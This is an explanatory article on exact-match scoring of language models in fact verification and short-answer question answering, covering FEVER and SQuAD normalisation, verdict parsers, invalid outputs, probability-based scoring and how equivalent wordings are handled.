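# Exact-match scoring of language models in fact verification and question answering

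## What exact match measures and how fact verification came to use it

Exact match (EM) scores a piece of text 1 if it equals a stored reference answer and 0 if it does not. Most versions first tidy both strings in a step called normalisation, for instance by putting them in lower case. Researchers use exact match to compare language models and other systems with short outputs on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with known answers. It is widely used in fact verification, where a system reads a claim and picks a verdict from a fixed list, and in short-answer question answering, where a system supplies a name, date, number or brief phrase.

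Exact match is older than chat models. Fact verification adopted it when systems chose a verdict by number, and much of the trouble with it today comes from models now having to write the verdict out.

### Claims, evidence and three labels

The standard benchmark for fact verification is FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built in two stages. Annotators first wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for example by negating a claim or swapping one entity for another. Annotators who did not know the source sentence then looked for evidence in the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages and labeled each claim.

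One of their examples is the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai." The sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes it because it places Kauai in Hawaii. A claim is labeled SUPPORTS if the selected sentences give strong reason to believe it, and REFUTES if they give stronger reason to believe it false. The third label, NOT ENOUGH INFO (NEI), is for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle.

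The reference label, against which a benchmark scores outputs, records how a claim relates to a body of text, not whether the claim is true. For example, Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to prefer NEI for "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence is a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer. Many readers would call the claim refuted, but the sentence does not rule out that she holds two citizenships. The FEVER team avoided the words TRUE and FALSE because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) adds that systems often do not assess the evidence itself, so "true" is too strong a word for what they have established. Other benchmarks divide verdicts differently, and the datasets in that survey have anywhere from two verdicts to 27.

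In *SQuAD*, the standard example for short-answer question answering, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight the answers in the text. For a passage on rain and snow, one question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the reference answer is "gravity". For another, about where water droplets collide with ice crystals, the reference answer is "within a cloud". The team collected at least two more answers from other crowdworkers for every question in the development and test sets, so that a system could earn credit by matching any of them. They restricted answers to stretches of the passage partly because these are easier to score than free-form answers.

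### The formula, and what normalisation does to a string

Suppose a benchmark has N items. For item i, write yᵢ for the system's output, Rᵢ for the set of reference strings, and norm for the normalisation. Then

EM = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxᵣ 1[norm(yᵢ) = norm(r)], where r runs over the references in Rᵢ.

The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The maximum means one matching reference is enough. Averaging over items gives the share of outputs that match, which most papers report as a percentage.

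Exact match normalises the system's answer and the reference answer, then checks whether they are equal. The official SQuAD script normalises text in four steps: it converts the text to lower case, removes punctuation, removes the articles "a", "an" and "the", and removes extra spaces. Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning code, hosts a copy of this script called *compute score*. If a system answers the question about droplets with "Within the cloud.", the script reduces the answer to "within cloud".

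| After this edit | Output | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within the cloud. | within a cloud |
| Lower case | within the cloud. | within a cloud |
| Punctuation removed | within the cloud | within a cloud |
| Articles and surplus spaces removed | within cloud | within cloud |

The strings are now equal and the output scores 1. "In a cloud" would become "in cloud" and score 0, though it answers the question just as well.

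The edits also have side effects. The script deletes punctuation without leaving a space, so "second-largest", a real SQuAD answer, becomes "secondlargest" and no longer matches an output of "second largest". It also deletes decimal points, so "1.5" becomes "15" and the script would accept either number for the other. "Vitamin A" loses its "A" because the script treats it as an article. These side effects matter little on a dataset where most answers are names and noun phrases, but they would matter more on one full of decimals.

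Normalisation differs between tools. Hugging Face's general-purpose exact-match metric ignores case and punctuation only if the user turns those options on, so by default "Gravity" scores 0 against "gravity". An exact-match score therefore means little unless its author states the normalisation. The author should also state how missing answers are treated. The SQuAD script, for example, counts an unanswered question in N and scores it 0.

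### Label accuracy, when a system can only choose

Thorne and colleagues treated the verdict as a three-way classification and measured it by label accuracy, the share of claims for which the predicted label equals the reference label. The FEVER scoring code, which another team's repository reproduces as *scorer.py*, converts both labels to upper case and tests whether the strings are equal. This is exact match with one reference label per claim and no normalisation other than upper-casing.

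For a classifier, exact match equals label accuracy. The classifier computes one number for each permitted label and picks the label with the largest. A lookup table then turns that label's position (1, 2 or 3) into its string. The three strings differ even when converted to upper case, so two strings are equal if and only if their positions are. The classifier cannot phrase a verdict differently, misspell it or surround it with other text, so a score of 0 on a claim always means that its verdict differs from the annotators'.

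In 2018 this described the whole field. The FEVER team ran a public competition that year, and Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, report that every team that described its system had treated the verdict as supervised classification. The winning team reached a label accuracy of 68.21%, where random guessing on the balanced test set would give 33.33%. (The official ranking used a joint score, which also asked for the right evidence.)

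Two years later, *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) put eleven datasets into one format, in which every item has an input string and a list of equally valid output strings. For FEVER, the claim is the input and the label is the output, which made the verdict a piece of text. *KILT* left out unanswerable items, so only supported and refuted claims remained. Any system that turns text into text could now take part, and a general text generator with a retrieval component beat more specialised approaches on fact checking. The scoring rule did not have to change, but the format does not stop a generator from writing something other than a label.

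### Four steps from prompt to score

When a model generates text, its score depends on the prompt, the output, the parser that extracts the verdict or answer, and the comparison with the reference answer. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) separates generation, parsing and scoring in its evaluation protocol, and reports how often a response contains one unambiguous answer separately from how often that answer is right. Many papers publish only the final percentage, where a failure at any of the four steps looks like a wrong verdict.

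Changing only the prompt can substantially change the result. In *An Empirical Study of Using ChatGPT for Fact Verification Task*, Chakraborty, Kulkarni and Li (2023) ran one version of ChatGPT on the FEVER development set with three prompts, using the same claims and official scorer each time. The model reached a label accuracy of 52.04% when asked only to choose between support, refute and NEI, and 53.00% when also asked to provide evidence. Accuracy rose to 72.12% with the third prompt, which had the model write and answer five questions about the claim before choosing. The whole gain can't be attributed to wording, since the third prompt also made the model do more work before choosing. Still, a label accuracy for "ChatGPT on FEVER" depends on both the model and the prompt.

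The model also has to produce a label. In *Linguistic Intelligence in Large Language Models for Telecommunications* (2024), researchers told four models to reply with only a class label and cut each reply off after three tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Llama-2 and Zephyr complied. Falcon and Mistral sometimes began with "Understood. I will" or "Based on the" and reached the limit before giving a label, which left no verdict for a parser to recover. They may well have been able to classify the text correctly, but the experiment can't show whether they were. Newer models follow such instructions far more reliably than these 2023-era ones, though a tight length limit can still cut off any model that starts with a preamble.

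Parsing can distort accuracy scores just as much when the model's output is fine. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three extraction rules to the same saved answers to school arithmetic problems and got accuracies of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. Authors also disagree about how to handle replies from which the parser extracts nothing. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) asked two language models for an exact label or a one-letter code and counted every other reply as invalid, and therefore wrong, in their answer accuracy. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), which also turned verdicts into letters, dropped unparsed runs from its data.

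A correct and cleanly parsed answer can still fail at the last step, when it is compared with the stored label. The FEVER paper prints its labels as SUPPORTED, REFUTED and NOTENOUGHINFO, but the strings in the data are SUPPORTS, REFUTES and NOT ENOUGH INFO. A model that used the paper's spelling would score 0 on every claim, because upper-casing doesn't fix the endings or the missing spaces. Chakraborty and colleagues offered ChatGPT the options "Support", "Refute" and "NEI". None of these equals a stored label, so they had to be converted before the official scorer could count any answer as correct.

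### False rejection and false acceptance

Identifying the scorer's errors requires a second judgment of each output, usually from human annotators. The scorer and the annotators can each mark an output correct or incorrect, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Humans judge the output correct | Humans judge the output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Scorer gives 1** | agreement (a outputs) | false acceptance (b outputs) |
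| **Scorer gives 0** | false rejection (c outputs) | agreement (d outputs) |

A false rejection is a correct output that the scorer marks wrong, such as "in a cloud" above. A false acceptance is a wrong output that the scorer marks correct, such as "15" where the reference is "1.5". With a fixed label set, a false acceptance happens only if the reference label is mistaken or the parser picks up the wrong word, for example SUPPORTS from a sentence explaining that nothing supports the claim. A lucky guess is not a false acceptance, because an output with the right verdict is correct however the system reached it.

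Exact match equals (a + b)/N. Human-judged accuracy, the share of outputs that annotators call correct, equals (a + c)/N. The difference is (b − c)/N, so false acceptances (b) and false rejections (c) can cancel out. If 100 outputs included ten of each, exact match would equal human-judged accuracy even though the scorer was wrong about 20 outputs. Agreement between the two averages is therefore weak evidence that a scorer judges individual outputs well.

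The same subtraction shows when a flawed scorer can still compare two systems fairly. If (b − c)/N is the same for both, it drops out of the difference between their scores. *Quasar* (2017), a pair of question-answering datasets, relies on a similar assumption. Its human testers lost credit for typing "0" where the reference was "zero", and the paper concedes that its metrics are far from perfect but holds that comparisons between systems may still be meaningful. That assumption is reasonable for systems that all copy their answers from the same passages, but much less safe when one model answers in two words and another in two sentences.

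### Why researchers accepted these errors

The most obvious reason for using exact match is speed. During four days in July 2018, teams in the FEVER competition sent in 86 submissions, each with a verdict for all 19,998 test claims. A string comparison can score each of these roughly 1.7 million verdicts almost instantly. Volunteers later began checking by hand the evidence systems had returned. When the organisers wrote their report, they had 1,003 annotations covering 618 of the 18,846 claims on which at least one system had failed. Judging evidence takes longer than judging a verdict, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the organisers could not have relied on human judgement to score the competition.

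Exact match also always gives the same strings the same score, so teams could test against hidden labels without having to trust a panel of judges. It is easy to audit because the organisers published the scoring code, and anyone who doubts a score of 0 can compare the output with the reference. These advantages have kept the rule in use well beyond FEVER. Srivastava and Memon (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation*, reviewed 52 question-answering datasets and found that the most common metrics for short answers were exact match and token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words.

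### Closed label sets and open answers

How much the errors matter depends on whether all the right answers can be listed in advance. They can for a FEVER claim, because only one of three strings is right. False rejections then come from the form of the output or from a bad reference label, and a better prompt or parser can remove the first kind. With so few labels, though, a system can get many claims right by guessing. A system that answered NEI to every claim in the 2018 test set would have had a label accuracy of 33.33%.

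Open answers have the reverse problem. They are hard to match by luck, and random guessing scored only 1.3% on the SQuAD test set, but exact match can reject correct answers because the references are only a sample of them. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answer to each question against the other crowdworkers' answers, humans got 77.0%. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", rather than real disagreement. A system that scores 77% could therefore be wrong on nearly a quarter of the questions or on hardly any.

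Some current work chooses its scorer to suit the type of question. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is correct, for free-text questions. For multiple-choice questions, it returned to exact match on the option letter after a human check showed that the judge was too lenient. It marked a response wrong if its extractor found no letter, which happened in 1.5% of 345,600 responses and in at most 4.2% for any one model. A fact-verification model that writes prose falls between the two cases, since it picks its verdict from a closed list but surrounds it with free text.

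## Finding the verdict in what the model wrote

The parser that extracts the verdict from a model's reply can be a single line of code. Whoever writes it decides which wordings count as an answer, and that choice can change both the models' scores and their ranking.

### Six replies to one claim

Suppose a model could reply in six ways to the FEVER claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", whose reference label is REFUTES. A strict parser removes spaces from both ends of the reply and accepts it only if it equals a label. A normalising parser also ignores case and punctuation. A substring parser ignores case, searches the whole reply for "support", "refute" or "not enough info", and returns the label for whichever appears first.

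| Reply | Strict | Normalising | Substring |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFUTES | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| refutes. | 0 (no label) | 1 | 1 |
| False | 0 (no label) | 0 (no label) | 0 (no label) |
| REFUTES. Kauai is in Hawaii. | 0 (no label) | 0 (no label) | 1 |
| The claim is not supported. | 0 (no label) | 0 (no label) | 0 (read as SUPPORTS) |
| SUPPORTS. No, wait: REFUTES. | 0 (no label) | 0 (no label) | 0 (read as SUPPORTS) |
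| Total | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

A human reader would probably accept four of these replies, or five if "False" means the same as REFUTES. "The claim is not supported" could mean either REFUTES or NEI. The strict parser finds a permitted label in only one of the replies and treats the rest as invalid outputs.

The substring parser is the most lenient of the three, but it makes a new kind of mistake. Both "not supported" and "unsupported" contain "supported", so the parser treats these denials as support. On this claim, the model loses a point it may have deserved, but if the reference label were SUPPORTS, the parser would wrongly mark the same answer correct.

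Taking the last label instead of the first would correctly read the reply in which the model corrects itself, but it would misread "There is not enough information to refute this", where the first label is the right one. No rule based on position alone gets both replies right, so a reliable parser has to check for negations and leave some replies unclassified.

### How often models break the format

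How much this matters depends on how often models write such replies. Chen and Li collected 470,400 replies from two models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The claims came from FEVER; its successor FEVEROUS, which adds tables as evidence; and SciFact, a set of scientific claims to be checked against paper abstracts. Half the prompts asked for a label and half for a letter. Chen and Li used a strict parser and limited replies to 16 tokens, which is enough for a label but not for much explanation.

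| Dataset and format | Replies per model | Invalid (Qwen) | Invalid (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, labels | 48,000 | 0 | 2,515 (5.2%) |
| FEVER, letters | 48,000 | 4 | 2,080 (4.3%) |
| FEVEROUS, labels | 48,000 | 0 | 2,379 (5.0%) |
| FEVEROUS, letters | 48,000 | 29 | 4,481 (9.3%) |
| SciFact, labels | 21,600 | 0 | 843 (3.9%) |
| SciFact, letters | 21,600 | 10 | 122 (0.6%) |

Qwen always followed the label format, while Llama failed to about one time in twenty. Switching to letters made Llama's failures much more common on FEVEROUS and much less common on SciFact. An invalid-output rate therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the dataset, and may not carry over to another benchmark.

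Normalisation would hardly have helped, because only 46 of Llama's 2,515 invalid replies in the label format on FEVER were surface variants, such as a label in the wrong case. Another 1,649 were a label followed by an explanation, and the remaining 820 had no single clear reading. Almost all the invalid replies ran to the full 16 tokens. A higher limit would not have helped the replies that began with a label, because under an exact-label rule an explanation of any length makes a reply invalid. Some of the other 820 might have reached a label with more tokens, but we can't tell from the saved text.

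Chen and Li then ran a more lenient parser on every saved reply. It ignores case, surrounding punctuation and the difference between spaces and underscores. It also accepts a label followed by an explanation, if only one reading is possible. Replies that contain two different labels, a negation, a hedge or a question stay invalid. Of the six replies about Kauai, the parser would accept the bare label, the lowercase one and the one with an explanation. It does not use the reference label, which would let it settle every doubtful reply in the model's favour.

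Changing the parser barely affected the study's main results, which concern how answer format and context length alter the benefit of better evidence. The largest shift among the twelve main effects was from 3.10 to 3.27 percentage points, and Qwen's effects were unchanged to two decimal places. Each effect is a difference between two conditions for the same model, so most parsing errors cancel out.

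Comparisons between the two models are more vulnerable to parsing errors, since nearly all the invalid replies are Llama's. On FEVER, Qwen's answer accuracy averaged about 58% and Llama's about 50%. About 5% of the Llama replies in that average were invalid. If all of them had contained the right verdict, Llama would have gained about 5 points and still trailed. Parsing errors therefore can't explain the whole gap, though they could have explained one of 3 or 4 points.

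### When an invalid output costs less than a wrong label

On FEVER an invalid output simply counts as wrong. On SciFact it can do less damage than a wrong label, because the main score is not an average over claims. The system judges each retrieved abstract separately, and the scorer computes

F1 = 2C / (P + R),

where R is the number of abstracts that are relevant according to the annotators, P is the number for which the system submits a verdict other than NEI, and C is the number of submitted abstracts with both the right label and the right supporting sentences. The scorer leaves an abstract out of the submission if the reply about it is invalid, just as it does for an NEI.

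Suppose there are ten relevant abstracts, and the system has submitted ten verdicts, six of them correct. Its F1 is 12/20, or 60%. The system then judges another relevant abstract. A correct verdict raises F1 to 14/21, or 67%. A wrong one lowers it to 12/21, or 57%, because it adds to the number of verdicts submitted but not to the number correct. An invalid reply changes neither number, so F1 stays at 60%. If the extra abstract were unrelated to the claim, an invalid reply would score the same as the correct answer, NEI.

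A system that produced gibberish whenever it was unsure could therefore beat one that guessed badly. Plain answer accuracy, which Chen and Li also report, does not have this loophole.

### Comparing parsers with human readers

People can test a parser by reading the same replies themselves. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues did this in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025) for multiple-choice questions, where the model picks from a short fixed list, as in fact verification. They ran eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Four annotators then read a sample of 1,000 replies and recorded each reply's final choice, or "no valid answer" if it had none.

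The team compared these readings with three automatic methods. The first was a list of 18 regular expressions, which are search patterns such as "answer is" followed by a letter. The second took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, regardless of what the model wrote. The third was xFinder, a language model that Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had trained to extract answers. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

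| Method | No format requested | Reasoning requested | Fixed format requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 |
| Option probabilities | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 |
| xFinder (8 billion parameters) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Another human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 |

When models answer in a fixed format, regular expressions and xFinder agree with people almost as closely as people agree with each other. When models reason at length, people still agree with each other, but the programs agree with them less closely. The longer replies are therefore hard for programs to interpret, though not especially ambiguous.

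The easy solution is to require a fixed format, such as a bare label. This makes the measurement more trustworthy but slightly lowers the models' performance. Measured with xFinder, the models did 1.7 points better across MMLU-Redux when the prompt left the format open, and 2.5 points better on science and mathematics questions.

Yu and colleagues measured how often evaluation programs extracted the right answer and how often they then marked the reply correctly, using tasks outside xFinder's training data. On tasks whose answers are category labels, the closest match to fact verification, the patterns in LM Eval Harness, a popular evaluation program, extracted the right answer from 83.8% of replies, compared with 95.4% for the larger version of xFinder. Yet the harness marked 97.5% of the replies correctly, slightly more than xFinder's 97.3%, so most of its extraction errors evidently didn't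 change the mark. This is probably because a failed extraction scores 0, which is also the correct mark when the model's answer is wrong. As models improve, a failed extraction is more likely to change the mark. If a model is right 95% of the time, nearly every failed extraction is a false rejection.

A trained extractor also makes mistakes that a search pattern can't. In one of Molfese and colleagues' examples, a model reasons that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then concludes "Answer: B. Africa". Annotators were instructed to mark such contradictory replies as having no valid answer. The team built 1,000 replies of this kind, and the larger xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them and assigned an option to the rest. It flagged 10.9% of replies that endorse several options at once.

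The same team also fed xFinder ambiguous replies that chose no single option. With one of their prompts, it picked an option anyway in 58.9% of cases, and 68.2% of those picks were correct. Picking at random among four options would give 25%. xFinder was partly solving the questions itself, so a model under test could get credit for correct answers that xFinder supplied.

### Long reasoning and unfinished answers

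Reasoning models make extraction even harder because they write a long train of thought before answering, which may include several options they go on to reject. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, applied five extraction rules to five such models on MMLU. One rule, which looked for phrases like "answer is X", ranked Qwen3-8B first, Qwen3-32B second and Qwen3-14B third. A broader version, which also accepted phrases like "X is the answer", ranked Qwen3-14B first and Qwen3-8B third. A reader who saw only one of these rankings could choose a model based on a small difference in pattern matching.

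Some replies contained no final answer to extract. Jo and colleagues capped each output at 4,096 tokens, and between 2.8% and 6.8% of outputs hit the cap before the model had finished thinking, mostly because it had started to repeat itself. The choice of extraction rule greatly affected how these outputs were scored. The phrase-based rule found no answer in 43.6% of Qwen3-14B's unfinished outputs. For Qwen3-8B, the team used a rule that takes the last single capital letter from A to D. This rule failed to find a letter in only 4.4% of the unfinished outputs, but the letter it took was wrong in 53.6% of them and right in 42.1%. Some of the right answers are probably luck, because a letter from the middle of an unfinished argument may be an option the model was about to reject.

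Jo and colleagues propose a remedy called Answer Regeneration. They give the model its original prompt and its own reasoning, add the word "Answer:", and have it state the answer again without further reasoning. All five models scored between 1.2 and 5.0 points higher this way than with their best extraction rule. The method also ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size, with the largest first. Jo and colleagues count this in its favour, but it is weak evidence, because a benchmark is meant partly to test whether larger models are better. They also read 300 outputs on which the two methods disagreed, and the regenerated answer matched their own reading far more often than the extracted one, which is better evidence.

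The extra step of restating answers can still change what the score measures. A DeepSeek model based on Llama scored 68.8% when it restated its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B restated them from the same reasoning. Qwen3-8B may have been better at spotting the conclusion, or it may have corrected some of the reasoning. If the original output is unfinished, the restating model has to supply the conclusion itself. Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for both steps. The score then at least reflects the work of only one model.

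### Reading probabilities instead of text

Some evaluations avoid parsing by never letting the model write. They end the prompt with something like "Answer:" and look up the probability that the model assigns to each permitted label as the next piece of text. For a prompt x and a label set L, the verdict is the label c in L with the highest P(c | x). Researchers often rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1:

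P′(c) = P(c | x) / Σ P(k | x), where k runs over the labels in L.

Invalid outputs then become impossible, as they were for the classifiers of 2018, but a language model may have been about to write something else. Suppose it gives SUPPORTS a probability of 0.00003 and REFUTES 0.00001, with nearly all the rest going to "Based". After rescaling, the scorer reports SUPPORTS at 75%. That looks fairly confident, but the model had only a 0.004% chance of starting with either label.

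Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, studied a prompt that causes this. It quotes a multiple-choice reading question, including the instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. It then asks how many of a hundred readers would answer correctly if they had seen only a short note about the passage, and permits the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On one item, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost exactly 1, and the five permitted numbers a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "A" and then, on the next line, "50". The model was answering the quoted question before making the forecast, but the scorer used only the first position and still returned a forecast.

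These forecasts were no better than chance at telling when the reader was right. The researchers measured this by AUC, the chance that a case where the reader was right gets a higher forecast than a case where the reader was wrong. A coin toss gives 0.5, and three Qwen3 models averaged 0.4929. The researchers then began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and read the probabilities after those words. With the same models, questions and permitted numbers, the average rose to 0.6152. Even so, fixing the position did not make the models good forecasters, as the improved forecasts had slightly larger squared errors than a constant forecast of 50%.

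The same scoring method would fail in the same way in fact verification, which the experiment didn't cover, if a chat model was likely to begin with a preamble or if the prompt quoted another question with its own answer instruction. In an ordinary test by Molfese and colleagues, option probabilities agreed less with human readers when the answer format was free (74.7) than when it was fixed (94.1), which suggests the same weakness.

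A simple check is to add up the labels' probabilities before rescaling them. If the total is below one half on most items, the model would usually have written something outside the label set. Guo and colleagues also recommend reading the model's unconstrained output and checking that the labels begin with different tokens. A label set containing both "NOT SUPPORTED" and "NOT ENOUGH INFO" could fail this last check because both labels may begin with the token "NOT", in which case a scorer that uses only the first token can't distinguish them.

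A low total is a warning, but the score may still be useful. In another of their tests, Qwen3 models judged whether their own answers to trivia questions were true or false. The words "True" and "False" together typically received less than a ten-millionth of the probability, but comparing their probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUC of 0.860. The only way to know whether such a score works is to test it against what it is supposed to measure.

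### A reply with two verdicts

The hardest case is a reply that contains two clear but contradictory verdicts. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested a fact-checking system in which a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters acts as the judge. The judge reads a claim and some passages, then fills in a form with a verdict on the claim, a stance and a confidence for each passage, an estimate of how much of the claim the evidence covers, and a written justification.

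A program then checks the form against four rules and replaces the verdict with NEI if it fails any of them:

- A verdict of supported or refuted needs at least one passage with the same stance and a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- A verdict of supported also needs the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- Passages that point in opposite directions require a verdict of "conflicting evidence", and that verdict requires such passages.
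- If the claim seems to report what somebody said, a second call to the model checks whether the passages establish who said what and when.

One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system found the sentence showing that the holiday does honour them. The judge marked this passage as refuting the claim and concluded in its justification that the claim is refuted, but it wrote "supported" in the verdict field. Because the program found no supporting passage, it changed the verdict to NEI.

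A parser that reads the verdict field gets SUPPORTS, a person who reads the justification gets REFUTES, and the system as a whole outputs NEI. Only REFUTES matches the reference label, so the score depends on which of the three is treated as the model's answer.

Someone deciding whether to use the whole system has to count the reply as NEI, since that is what users would see. For comparing judge models, the verdict field is the best choice. The form reserved it for the answer before anyone had seen the reply, and a scorer that credits whichever half of a contradictory reply is right gives the model two attempts. The argument for counting the reply as REFUTES is that the mistake looks clerical, because the judge's reasoning about the evidence was right. The same thing happened on four other claims in the main experiment, all of them refuted claims with correct reasoning and a wrong verdict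 field.

A scorer could allow for this without giving a second attempt by always following the passage stances when they all contradict the verdict field. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judge models identical evidence and found 27 such contradictions, spread over eight of the models. The stances matched the reference label in 19 cases, which included all 14 from the three Qwen models but only 5 of the 13 from other families. A researcher who developed the rule using only Qwen models would therefore have overestimated how well it works on others.

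Molfese and colleagues' annotators would have labelled a contradiction like this as having no valid answer, which is probably the most accurate description of what the judge wrote. The reply still scores 0 under exact match, but the label distinguishes a confused reply from a wrong verdict and from a considered judgment that the evidence is insufficient.

The validation rules can also make parsing errors. On 100 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, the judge's verdicts were right 71 times before validation and 65 times after it. Most of the damage came from the rule about reported statements, which is triggered by a list of words such as "said" and "declared". It made the same mistake as the substring parser when it fired on a claim that 35% of revenue goes to states, because "states" can also be a verb. Over the whole experiment, the rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of which had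 matched the reference label.

On the 100 ordinary FEVER claims, by contrast, the rules raised correct verdicts from 80 to 81. Their effect also varied by judge, from four more correct verdicts to fifteen fewer over 293 claims. Pavlíček and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy before and after validation. Without the first figure, the judge would have seemed to return NEI too often on AVeriTeC, when in many cases it had returned a definite verdict and a rule had changed it to NEI.

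### Is following the format part of the task?

Strict parsing is defensible because the prompt told the model to reply with a label and nothing else. A program that files verdicts in a database can't use a reply it can't read, however sound the reasoning. Every model gets the same instruction, and it isn't hard to follow. Qwen followed it in all 117,600 of its replies in Chen and Li's label format. Strict parsing also spares researchers from interpreting muddled replies, which even a purpose-built extractor often misreads.

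Yu and colleagues reply that benchmarks exist to measure knowledge and reasoning, not merely the ability to follow instructions. They add that developers can tune models to produce the phrases that popular parsers look for, which would raise scores without making the models better at the task. Including format-following in a measure of fact verification also makes the measure less stable, because a model may follow one answer format better than another. Llama's share of invalid replies on FEVEROUS nearly doubled when the prompt asked for letters instead of labels, but this doesn't mean it had become worse at checking facts.

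Both sides can have what they want if researchers score the two abilities separately. When every invalid output counts as wrong,

EM = v · a,

where v is the share of outputs that are valid and a is the accuracy among the valid ones. A model with v = 100% and a = 60% has an exact-match score of 60%, and so does one with v = 75% and a = 80%. The first needs to get better at judging claims. The second may only need a better prompt.

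Reporting *a* alone would be a mistake, though, because the valid outputs may not be a representative sample. If a model tends to ramble on difficult claims, its valid outputs will mostly concern easy ones, and *a* will make the model look better than it is.

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a model's accuracy can depend on whether undecided claims are counted. Five models classified 61,514 claims and were asked to reply with only "true", "false" or "no verdict". GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, at 73.31%, but gave no verdict on 43.02% of the claims. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy must leave out the undecided claims. Over all the claims, GPT-4o gave the right verdict on only about 42%. GPT-3.5 had a lower accuracy of 69.44%, but it left just 16.57% of claims undecided, so it was right on about 58% of all claims. "No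 verdict" was a permitted reply here, not a failure of format, but leaving out badly formatted replies would affect accuracy in the same way. Because the paper reports both rates, a reader who needs a verdict on every claim can work out that GPT-3.5 was the better choice.

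## When differently worded verdicts and answers mean the same

The verdict a parser finds in a model's output may not be one of the permitted labels. For example, a model may write "False" where the benchmark uses REFUTES. In question answering, a model may give a correct name that isn't among the reference answers. Exact match scores both as 0. Whether 0 is the right score depends on how the benchmark defines its labels or on what the question asks.

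### Two definitions of equivalence

A label stands for a set of cases. Write D(L) for all the pairs of claim and evidence to which a benchmark's guidelines assign the label L, and M(w) for all the pairs that some other wording w correctly describes. The wording is equivalent to the label if the two sets are the same:

M(w) = D(L).

A wording w can be scored as label L if all the cases it describes, M(w), are among the cases L covers, D(L). "The evidence gives a different date" describes only some refuted claims, but it still counts as REFUTES because every claim it describes is refuted. A wording that describes everything in D(L) but also cases outside it can't be scored as L, because another verdict could also fit.

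Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, give a similar one-way definition for open answers. A system's answer can replace the reference if it keeps all the relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous, given the question and the passage. For example, one SQuAD question asks why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, and the reference answer is just "location". An answer that also says Warsaw lies where several big floral regions meet improves on the reference. If the longer answer were the reference, "location" alone would leave out important information.

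Under both definitions, equivalence is different from general similarity of meaning. Another question in their data asks how two classes of computational problem, NP and co-NP, are believed to be related. The reference answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP". A system's answer, "P is not equal to NP", has nearly the same wording and the same topic but is wrong. "Queen Bees" and "women" have little in common, but they are equivalent answers to a question about who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world, because the passage uses "Queen Bees" as a metaphor for women. Verdict labels are an extreme case, since SUPPORTS and REFUTES are closely related words but confusing them is the worst error a fact-verification system can make.

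### Is "False" the same verdict as REFUTES?

A claim is false in ordinary English if it doesn't match the facts, but FEVER's labels depend only on the evidence. Two made-up items show how a claim's FEVER label can differ from the ordinary verdict.

| Claim | Evidence supplied | In fact | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. | False | NEI |
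| Pluto has five known moons. | Pluto has three known moons. (an article from 2010) | True | REFUTES |

The evidence about the Eiffel Tower does not include its location, so the correct label is NEI. The claim is false, but a model that writes "False" is wrong because the task is to judge the claim by the evidence. The second claim is true, because astronomers found two more moons in 2011 and 2012, but the evidence contradicts it. A model that goes by the evidence should choose REFUTES, while one that goes by its own knowledge would write "True".

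"False" means the same as FEVER's REFUTES label only if the model is judging the claim against the evidence. A prompt can ensure this by telling the model to answer "False" if the passage contradicts the claim. If the prompt only asks whether the claim is true, a reply of "False" could be based on the passage or on the model's memory, and the reply doesn't show which. On FEVER, the difference probably matters little for refuted claims, since most claims that Wikipedia contradicts are also false. It matters more for NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, which a knowledgeable model may judge true or false even though the evidence doesn't settle them.

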